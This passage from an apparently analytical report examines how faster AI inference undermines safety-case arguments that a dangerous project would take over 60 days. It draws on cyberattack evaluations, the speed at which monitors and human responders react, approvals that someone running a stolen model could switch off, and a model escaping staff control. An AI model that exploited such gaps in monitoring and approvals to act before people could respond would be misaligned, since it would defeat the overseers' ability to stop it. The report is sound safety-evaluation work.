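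GDPval is probably a favourable case. Its 88% share is more than twice the 41% for the developers' coding requests, perhaps because professional reports involve long stretches of writing and few slow programs. A developer who applied the 5.6-fold speedup to a project full of slow experiments would greatly overestimate the time saved.

### Fewer tokens per task

A model can also finish sooner by writing fewer tokens. If a new model needs a fraction r of the tokens the old one used, its sequential thinking takes ar/k instead of a/k. Halving the tokens saves as much thinking time as doubling the speed, and it works on any hardware.

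OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model takes about 47% less time per task than GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. The times are simulated. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that the company estimated such times for the earlier model by looking at how its models behave in production and calculating the delay from the tokens and tool calls in each task, and warns that real results may vary substantially. If OpenAI used the same method for Astra, it calculated the 47% rather than measuring it.

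The software company GitLab ran its own test of the two models on coding tasks. Astra used 42.7% fewer tokens per run and finished a typical run 43.4% faster. At the 95th percentile of run time, it was 49.2% faster. The similar savings in tokens and time are consistent with generation taking most of the time, but they don't prove that it did, because a model that writes less may also use fewer tools.

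Astra also solved fewer tasks, 63.3% compared with 76.7% for Sol. Suppose somebody repeats every failed task until it succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance of success. Sol would then need 1.30 attempts per solved task on average, and Astra would need 1.58. If "43.4% faster" means 43.4% less time, Astra would save about 31% of the time per solved task instead of 43%. In practice, some tasks would fail every time and somebody has to notice each failure, so the real saving could be smaller.

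In other comparisons, a model uses fewer tokens without losing ability. At maximum effort, Astra used about a third as many output tokens as Claude Fable 5.1 for the same score on the Artificial Analysis (2026) intelligence index. If both models generated tokens at the same rate and spent all their time on output, Astra would finish in about a third of the time. But the index covers many short tests, and the ratio could differ for a long project.

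A developer who tracks only tokens per second would miss these gains. In the earlier software project, unlimited copies at the original speed took 18 days, of which 13.5 were sequential thinking. With 42.7% fewer tokens and no increase in speed, that thinking takes 7.7 days and the project takes 12.2, within the 14-day deadline. This assumes that the new model can do the project and saves the same share of tokens in the sequential part as in the rest. Standard speeds have hardly changed since 2023, so an old assumption about speed could still be accurate while the estimate of project time is badly out of date.

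### Computer intrusion

Testers usually record how far a model gets in a simulated attack and how many tokens it uses, so it is hard to work out how long the model took. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. It would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In results from May 2026, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's "Cooling Tower" simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

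AISI plots progress against tokens, up to 100 million per attempt. If one copy of the model generated all 100 million as output at 50 tokens per second, an attempt would take 23 days. But most of an agent's tokens can be old text that the model rereads at every step. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, output made up about 0.34% of all tokens. At that share, 100 million tokens would include about 340,000 output tokens, which take just under two hours to generate at 50 tokens per second and less than eight minutes at 750.

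The range from two hours to 23 days is too wide to be of much use, but where the true figure falls within it matters a great deal for the bottleneck argument. If it is near two hours, generation takes up a tiny part of a 14-day deadline even at the Standard speed, so faster generation would make little difference to whether the attack succeeds. AISI could settle this by publishing elapsed times alongside its token counts, with separate figures for generation and for waiting on the network.

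ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reports that Sol succeeded on 24.9% of its tasks within two hours and 33.7% within six. If generation took all of the time, a copy three times faster could reach 33.7% in two hours. Any time spent waiting for tools would reduce that gain. OpenAI ran the test on a faster internal service and then adjusted the times to match its public one, so some runs exceeded the limits after adjustment.

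Real attacks are longer than this. AISI says they involve dozens of steps across several machines and take human experts many hours, days or weeks. Intruders sometimes have to wait for the victim's systems and staff. They may also choose not to use all the speed available, because a burst of activity is easier to notice.

Human decisions can take up much of the remaining time. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that used Claude to target about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. TechTalks' *How Anthropic discovered and blocked an AI-orchestrated cyber attack* (2025) reports that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign and that a human operator stepped in only at critical decision points.

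That percentage describes the work, not the time. Suppose an intrusion takes an AI system 20 hours of generation and stops five times for a decision, and the operator takes four hours to answer each time, for a total of 40 hours. At 14 times the speed, generation takes 1.4 hours and the total falls to 21.4, so the intrusion finishes less than twice as fast. If the operator answered within five minutes each time, the total would fall to under two hours. In this example, the human delay matters far more than any further increase in token speed, and the operator can shorten it by watching more closely or by letting the model decide.

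### AI research

In Chang and colleagues' study, an agent working on machine learning competition problems spent 90% of its time on experiments, in runs of up to several hours. If it generated tokens 14 times as fast, it would finish only about 10% faster.

Part of the reason is that training is also sequential. A training run is a long series of small updates to the model's weights, each starting from the weights the previous update produced. More chips can shorten each update up to a point, but faster decoding usually can't.

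Some experiments consist mostly of generating text, such as testing a model on a benchmark. Er reports that Sol Ultrafast answered all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge, in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. These are different models, so the sevenfold gap isn't due only to token speed, but finishing an evaluation in half a day instead of three lets researchers start the next experiment sooner. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers during training and learns from how good they are. Faster generation shortens the time spent producing those answers, although the updates still have to happen in order.

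OpenAI says its research staff often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. With Ultrafast, it sees this loop "tightening to support multiple iterations during the workday". That cannot be true of all experiments. If a 12-hour batch consisted of 90% experiments and 10% generation, Ultrafast would shorten it to about 10.9 hours. To fit two batches into an eight-hour day, generation would have to account for at least about 72% of the original time. OpenAI's claim is plausible for research in which models do most of the work, such as searching documents and querying data, but it is not evidence that long training runs get shorter.

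How much bottlenecks limit automated AI research depends on the kind of research. Work on prompts, evaluations and the software around a model could speed up a lot. Work on how to train large models would speed up much less, unless faster researchers found ways to learn the same things from smaller or fewer training runs.

### Laboratory biology

Using a faster model to plan an experiment does not make cells grow faster. A culture that doubles once a day needs ten days to grow about a thousandfold. Many assays, which test what a sample contains or does, also take a fixed time, and a researcher often needs the result before choosing the next step.

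*The Novelty Bottleneck* gives an extreme example. Even if an AI system could design a perfect drug in seconds, clinical trials would still take years. Waiting for regulators, deliveries and equipment adds more time. Someone working outside the law may not need regulators' approval or clinical trials, but growth and testing still take time.

None of the timing studies of agents covers laboratory work, so there is no measured share of generation time to put into the formula. The earlier laboratory project, with 13.5 days of waiting and 4.5 days of sequential thinking, is only an illustration. In a real project, planning may take weeks and the experiments days, or the reverse. Sometimes a technician's skill at the bench limits the pace, and faster instructions do not improve that skill. A developer who wants to rely on the waiting time in biology should get estimates from people who have done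 similar experiments, including how often the experiments fail.

### Waits that change

The amount of outside waiting depends partly on the model's decisions, which can change the number of waits. Suppose the laboratory project's 13.5 days of waiting consist of three rounds of experiments that take 4.5 days each. With unlimited copies at 14 times the original speed, the project takes 13.8 days. If the copies use a good simulation to rule out one round in advance, it takes 9.3 days, which meets a 10-day deadline that no increase in token speed could meet on its own. If a round fails and must be repeated, the project takes 18.3 days.

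Simulations work best for processes that people already understand well. To build an accurate simulator for something new, researchers need experimental data, and collecting it can take as long as the experiments they hoped to avoid. Better planning needs less of this data. A model that checks its instructions before an experiment starts may avoid a mistake that would waste several days, and a fast model can do a lot of checking in an hour.

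Software offers more ways to save time. Chang and colleagues found that repeated queries made up 67.3% of 373,678 queries from a commercial AI search service. Storing earlier results removed about a third of the redundant searches and saved 19.3% of the total search time. An agent can also start a search before it has finished writing, as in SPORK, or run several tools at once. Programmers can prepare a working environment in advance so the agent doesn't have to wait for it to start.

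Newer models may also use tools less often. The app-building company Lovable told OpenAI that GPT-5.6 needed about 25% fewer steps and 35 to 48% fewer tool calls than the model it replaced. Fewer steps and calls save waiting time as well as tokens, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a customer's comment in a product announcement. Some tool time is wasted, for example when a command fails and the model tries again. *AgentLens* (2026) measures this wasted time separately, and a more reliable model would reduce it. The paper tested several agent programs, and in all of them waiting for the model took up the largest part of the running time.

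People can add delays faster than better models remove them. *The Novelty Bottleneck* treats human judgement as the serial part of AI-assisted work, because a person has to make the decisions that the AI system cannot predict. The paper also calculates how often a person has to check the work. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a series of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and the person has to check every 22 steps to keep the chance of an undetected error below 20%. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the person has to check every 223 steps.

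A project of 1,000 steps would therefore need 45 checks with the less reliable model and four with the more reliable one. If each check takes an hour, people would spend 45 hours or four hours checking. Running either model faster would not reduce those hours, so a more reliable model can save more time than a faster one. These calculations assume that errors are independent and that people find all of them. According to the paper, human effort is likely to remain proportional to the size of the task, although automatic tests or models that learn during a task could change that.

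Developers also deliberately add delays. In Codex, Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, but it waits for a reply before making consequential decisions. OpenAI's safety checks can pause a task until the user has reviewed it, and in the API they stop the task altogether. Approvals may already slow down ordinary coding. Zhu and colleagues found that 77.8 of the 418.1 hours Codex spent on tools were not spent running them, and they suspect that approvals caused many of the longest delays.

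Ten approvals that each take 12 hours would add five days to the software project. With unlimited copies at 14 times the original speed, the project would take 10.5 days instead of 5.5. Someone running a stolen model could turn the approvals off and accept that more mistakes would go unnoticed.

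## What speed gains do to arguments that a model is not dangerous

Suppose a developer's safety case assumes that a certain dangerous project would take a model more than 60 days, however many copies run, because some steps must happen in sequence. If defenders would notice and respond within 60 days, the developer can conclude that the model can't finish the project in time. But the assumption leaves out how fast each copy runs, so faster inference can make it false even if the model doesn't change.

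### What the 60-day premise assumes

With unlimited copies, the project takes as long as its sequential thinking, divided by the speed multiple k, plus its outside waiting. The premise is therefore true only if

days of sequential thinking / k + days of outside waiting > 60

Suppose one copy would need 300 days, made up of 228 days of divisible thinking, 60 of sequential thinking and 12 of waiting (a = 0.20, c = 0.04). At the original speed, unlimited copies need 72 days, so the premise is true. But the 12 days of waiting leave only 48 for thinking, so the premise fails once copies run 60/48 = 1.25 times as fast. If the same 72 days consisted mostly of waiting, the premise could be true at any speed:

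| Speed multiple (k) | 60 days thinking, 12 waiting | 36 days thinking, 36 waiting | 10 days thinking, 62 waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| 1.25 | 60 | 64.8 | 70 |
| 2.5 | 36 | 50.4 | 66 |
| 14 | 16.3 | 38.6 | 62.7 |

The estimate of a can also be wrong. If attackers found a way to split a fifth of the 60 days of sequential thinking among their copies, the project would take 60 days even at the original speed, and the premise would be false.

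Suppose the model is GPT-5.6 Sol and the developer made these estimates in July 2026, when Sol ran at about 54 tokens per second in the Standard tier. On 13 August, OpenAI previewed the Ultrafast tier, which runs Sol up to 14 times faster. For anyone with access, the minimum falls from 72 days to about 16. The weights are the same, so a benchmark that only scores answers should give about the same result. Even OpenAI's cheaper Fast mode, at 2.5 times the Standard speed, would reduce the minimum to 36 days.

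### What capability tests record

Capability tests would reveal this change only if they measured time, and many measure tokens instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, gives success on the 869 hacking challenges in ExploitGym as a function of the number of output tokens. OpenAI capped tokens but not elapsed time. An attempt that uses a million tokens would take about five hours at 54 tokens per second and 22 minutes at 750, but it would count the same in the results.

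Developers can use token counts to detect when a model becomes more efficient. On SRE-Bench, where models have to work out how a program functions without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the problems in up to four attempts each. Sol solved 68.7% and used about four times as many output tokens. At the same serial speed, an attacker would save time on such work by using Astra instead of Sol, and a developer could calculate the saving from the token counts. Running the same model on a faster tier also saves time, but it doesn't change the token counts.

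Other tests describe tasks by how long they take people. In an OpenAI test, Astra scored 78% on real bugs from the company's own research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. These times measure a task's difficulty, not the model's speed. A model could take ten minutes to fix a bug that took a researcher two days. A model's success on 16-hour tasks therefore doesn't mean that it needs 16 hours for them, or that it couldn't finish a 60-day human project in a week.

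A test with a time limit can detect a change in speed. In PostTrainBench Lite, an agent gets one H100 chip and five hours to improve a small open model. If it generates tokens faster, it has more time left for training runs, so its score could rise even though its weights haven't changed. But a test can measure time without measuring the agent's speed. In NanoGPT, another of OpenAI's tests, the score depends on how quickly the agent's training program runs, not on how quickly the agent wrote it.

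OpenAI's experts also timed Astra on longer projects. In one, they asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, with up to 64 subagents (copies working under the main one) and no expert guidance. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but on a version of the browser that lacked some of its normal protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. Astra also succeeded against the kernel of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. So a premise that Astra needs 60 days to find and exploit flaws like these would already be false at the speed OpenAI ran it, whatever that speed was.

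Estimating how long the same work would take in another tier requires knowing that speed. The card's sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement do not appear to give a serving speed for these tests. Suppose the experts used the Standard tier and generation took 80% of the 41 hours for the browser. With generation at eight times the speed, the project would take about 12 hours. If generation took only 40% of the original time, the project would take about 27 hours. The saving would be smaller if the experts already had a faster service.

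Developers could report elapsed time without much extra work. OpenAI tested Sol on ExploitGym with limits of two and six hours, and published simulated times for Astra on ordinary computer tasks. A useful report would give the elapsed time, the share of it spent on generation, and the serial speed, so that others could calculate how long the same work would take at a different speed.

### What OpenAI reported about Astra Ultrafast

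Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI says a model reaches this level if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition has a time limit, so a faster tier cannot move a model across the threshold. However, OpenAI does consider time in its threat analysis, which assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attack requires.

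OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and by 1 October was offering it in Ultrafast mode, which is up to eight times faster than Standard. We found no report of new safety testing for this mode in Harris's post, OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, or the system card's change log (as of 20 October). The log does include a 29 September appendix on "dots", always-on agents that OpenAI built from Astra's existing abilities, so the company sometimes updates the card for a new product that uses the same model. OpenAI described trials with customers for the earlier preview of Sol in Ultrafast mode, but we found no mention of new safety testing.

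OpenAI may have tested the faster modes without publishing the results. The card's account of Astra's safeguards summarizes a longer internal report, which OpenAI keeps private partly because it could help attackers.

It is also unclear how much new testing Astra needed. In cybersecurity, OpenAI no longer argues that the model is unable to cause serious harm, so there is no such argument for extra speed to undermine. OpenAI still relies on limits to Astra's ability in biology, where the model has not reached the Critical level, but the tests behind that judgement mostly measure the quality of predictions. In one test, Astra had to predict which variants of a virus shell would assemble. It scored 0.528, below OpenAI's provisional threshold of 0.600, and generating the same predictions faster would not raise the score.

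Speed matters more for Astra's safeguards. Inside OpenAI, a monitoring system alerts staff, who can stop a model that misbehaves. If someone takes 30 minutes to respond, a copy running at 50 tokens per second generates 90,000 tokens in that time, and one running eight times faster generates 720,000. OpenAI says the monitoring for outside customers is asynchronous, so the model can continue while the system checks its work. The system card describes a monitor that can intervene in severe cases without waiting for a person. A control argument that depends on human responses should therefore specify how fast the model runs.

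The published advice on safety cases from Clymer and colleagues could apply to inference speed, although their summary and recommendations do not appear to mention it. Their standard inability argument requires the developer to show that the model will remain incapable even if it learns or somebody modifies it during deployment. A faster chip involves neither change, so this requirement does not cover it. Their discussion of scaffolding, the software that people build around a model, is more relevant. A red team probably won't find the best scaffolding, so the developer could track progress and reassess the model when scaffolding improves. Serial speed raises the same problem, since other people can improve it without the developer's involvement.

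### Stating the premise in tokens

The developer could avoid much of this problem by estimating the length of the sequential thinking in tokens. At 54 tokens per second, 60 days of thinking is about 280 million tokens. The premise would then read:

*The longest chain of dependent reasoning is about 280 million output tokens, and outside waiting adds at least 12 days. The project therefore takes more than 60 days with any number of copies, as long as no copy runs faster than 67 tokens per second.*

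Anyone can now compare 67 tokens per second with the speeds on offer and see how fragile the original premise was. The figures also go out of date for different reasons, so it helps to record them separately:

| Figure | What to record | When to check it again |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential thinking | Tokens in the longest chain of dependent steps | A new model or working method needs fewer tokens |
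| Speed | Fastest serial speed available to an attacker | A faster tier, chip or decoding method appears |
| Copies | Number of copies an attacker could run at that speed | Computing power becomes cheaper |
| Outside waiting | Days for each round, and number of rounds | Better tools or simulations make some rounds unnecessary |

Assuming unlimited copies is cautious and makes little difference to the developer's estimate in this example, because even with 1,000 copies the project takes only about five hours longer than the 72-day minimum. An attacker who can run only ten copies needs at least about 95 days. A developer who relies on such a limit should say how fast those ten copies run, since an attacker can often run a few fast copies instead of many slow ones.

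A developer also has to estimate how much faster copies might become while the safety case is in force. The highest speed at which anybody runs a model of similar size and design is a better starting point than past growth, which is unreliable because premium speeds rise in sudden jumps. For a model with a trillion parameters, that speed is at least the 1,000 tokens per second Xiaomi reports on ordinary GPUs. If the developer doubles it as a margin, the 280 million tokens take 1.6 days and the whole project takes 13.6 days.

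So the developer could claim a minimum of about 13 days, nearly all of it waiting. To claim 60 days with the same margin, the developer would need a chain of sequential thinking that takes almost five years at the Standard speed. Few projects are likely to contain a chain that long, so a long minimum usually has to come from waiting on outside processes.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent auditors monitor whether a safety case still holds and revoke the certification if it doesn't. They also suggest turning general guidelines into precise standards where possible, such as the requirement that aircraft navigation systems estimate their position to within ten nautical miles. A maximum serial speed could be another such standard. An AI company knows about its new tiers before customers do, so it can recalculate the minimum before each launch, which takes a few minutes if the figures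 are in the safety case. The company would also need to rerun some capability tests in the new tier to check that faster generation has not changed the quality of the answers.

### Models that anyone can run

For an open-weight model, the speed of the developer's own service is almost irrelevant, because anyone can download the weights and run them on the fastest hardware they can buy or rent, with whatever software they like. Artificial Analysis gives two speeds for Gemma 4 31B, 35 and 3,431 tokens per second. Sequential thinking that takes 60 days at the lower speed would take about 15 hours at the higher one.

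Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model when faster hardware arrives. The developer of a closed model can remove or limit access to a service tier, and can redo the safety case every few months. An open model that was safe on the chips available at its release may have to remain safe on chips made several years later, so the margin for speed has to cover the whole period in which somebody might still want to use it. The speed assumption should also account for other companies that host open models, since they may offer fast hardware to customers the developer would have refused.

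The original minimum time is still wrong even though an old open model will eventually be much weaker than newer ones and defences may improve over the same years. A developer who expects better defences to keep the model safe is relying on a separate premise, which needs its own evidence.

An argument that a closed model is not dangerous needs more than one speed assumption, because customers, thieves and the company's own staff can run the model at different speeds. The staff, or a model that escapes their control, may have access to a faster internal service than any customer.

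### Bottlenecks outside the model

A developer might answer that the focus on token speed is misplaced because most delays have other causes. Steve Newman makes a strong argument of this kind about AI research in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. The forecast that accompanied AI 2027 estimates that people would need about 117 years, without AI's help or more computing power, to get from an AI system that can do any coding task to one that is much better than people at everything. It then divides the time for each stage of that progress by a speedup that begins at 5 and eventually reaches 2,000, so the whole process takes only a few years.

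Newman objects that such speedups are possible only if AI accelerates almost every part of the work. AI research also includes collecting data, designing evaluations and supervising training runs. He imagines 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI barely helps with ten of them, at least 1% of the work takes as long as before, and progress can become at most 100 times faster. In his experience, Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast.

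The forecasters had partly anticipated this, pointing out that an AI system that chose much better experiments could more than double the rate of progress even if running the experiments took half of researchers' time and got no faster. Newman replied that AI research has too many different parts for skill at one to make up for all the others.

In the discussion below his post, a participant whom the others call Ryan gave an answer based on serial speed. In the forecast, the AI researchers are at least as good as the best people and work 30 times faster. Even if the ten activities could not be split among copies, each copy would finish them 30 times faster, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000.

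That is correct if the remaining 1% is all thinking. If half of it is spent waiting for experiments, the limit is 1/(0.005/30 + 0.005), or about 190. Ryan accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could be a serious bottleneck, and argued that this was the objection Newman needed to make. He expected AI systems with much better judgement to get over 100 times as much out of the same computing power, but this is an extrapolation from the differences between human researchers.

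A co-author of AI 2027 agreed with Ryan and wrote that "our analysis stands firm", but added that they were very uncertain. Newman then conceded that his point about Amdahl's law rested mainly on a misunderstanding. He had thought that the forecast's "superhuman AI researcher" might still be bad at some of the work, but the forecasters meant a system with no weakness serious enough to hold it back. The dispute moved to how long such a system would take to build, and Newman thought it would take longer than the forecast suggests.

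The forecast's figure of 30 means that the AI finishes coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time the company's best engineer needs, including any waiting. It is not a token speed. If the engineer spends one hour of a ten-hour task waiting for programs to run, even an AI that thought instantly would still need that hour, so it would be only ten times faster unless it needed fewer runs or had faster machines. Faster inference alone therefore can't justify the figure.

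Newman's objection supports the 60-day premise if that premise is based on outside waiting and the developer has measured the waiting in the project at hand. Newman also points out that speed doesn't supply a missing skill, giving the example of an army of fast AI systems that are bad at choosing experiments. In a similar case from Astra's system card, the security company Irregular found that Astra could solve 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Faster generation may not help a model that cannot do a step at all, but it could be enough for one that fails only because it runs out of time.

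In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt a new technology and change how they work. This is a good reason to doubt that faster inference will quickly produce faster economic growth, but a weaker reason to believe a 60-day premise, because an attacker needs only one project to succeed and doesn't need a whole industry to reorganise. Slow adoption could even help the attacker if its targets are slow to use AI in their defence.

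### Price, access and quality

Faster inference costs more, so many attackers might not be able to afford the fastest tier. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for Astra at the Standard rate and $100 in Fast mode. If Ultrafast costs six times the Standard rate for Astra, as it does for GPT-6.1 Sol, the 280 million tokens of sequential thinking would cost $84,000.

Input could cost much more than output. Output made up only 0.34% of all tokens in the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied. At that share, the project would involve about 82 billion input tokens. Even if nearly all of them qualified for OpenAI's lowest input price of $1 per million, they would add about $490,000 at the Ultrafast rate, bringing the total to roughly $580,000. That cost would deter an amateur but probably not a government or a well-funded criminal group. Anyone who argues from cost should therefore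 specify which attackers it would exclude.

The scarcity of fast inference gives less lasting protection. In August, only selected customers could use Sol in Ultrafast mode. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, a sign-up page for other customers, says that capacity is limited and that OpenAI will choose customers by workload and available capacity. By 1 October, OpenAI was offering Astra in Ultrafast mode through its API, and its guide states that all Astra users have access to both Fast and Ultrafast modes. A developer who relied on scarcity in August would have lost that protection within two months. Even while access is restricted, the restriction is a control measure, and it does not apply to someone who has stolen the weights.

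Faster models used to be weaker, and many still are. When OpenAI introduced Ultrafast, it acknowledged that this kind of speed had usually required a smaller or more specialised model. This trade-off was a good objection to arguments that paired a strong model's abilities with a small model's speed. The objection doesn't apply to a tier that runs the strong model at high speed, if the provider has not reduced its quality. It still holds for diffusion models and small models on special chips until someone tests whether the fast model can do the dangerous project.

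### Defenders with faster models

Defenders can use the same tiers. OpenAI lists security response among Ultrafast's intended uses, and its engineers use Ultrafast when a system fails. The model reads logs, suggests what to check next and helps prepare a fix while the evidence is still changing. The engineers still decide whether the fix is right and when to install it.

How much faster AI helps defenders depends on how much of their time they spend waiting on outside steps. Suppose the project from the 60-day premise needs a software flaw to stay open throughout, and the victim takes 43 days to patch it, the median for flaws that attackers already exploit. Three of those days go to analysing the flaw and writing the patch, and the other 40 to testing, approval and installation. At the Standard speed, the attacker needs 72 days and fails. If both sides use copies that are 14 times faster,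 the attacker needs 16.3 days and the victim still needs 40.2. The attack now succeeds because the speedup saves the attacker almost 56 days but the victim fewer than three.

Faster detection could have the opposite effect. Suppose AI systems that examined every alert cut the median time before a victim notices an intruder from Mandiant's figure of 14 days to two. An attacker who had to spend the project's 12 days of waiting inside the victim's network would probably fail, however fast the attacker's model ran. Copies of a model can share much of the work of reading logs, so defenders don't need the fastest tier for all of it. Speed helps them most when they have to follow an intruder from one machine to the next.

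Defenders can also find flaws before attackers do. After the browser and operating-system tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches for the flaws it had found, and OpenAI sent the findings to the software's developers. Those developers still have to release the patches, and users have to install them.

Access to the strongest models also favours defenders for now. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI restricts Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Selected defenders can therefore use abilities that attackers are not supposed to get through the public service. That advantage would shrink if someone stole Astra's weights or released an open model with similar abilities, because attackers could then run the model without these restrictions on the fastest hardware they could find.
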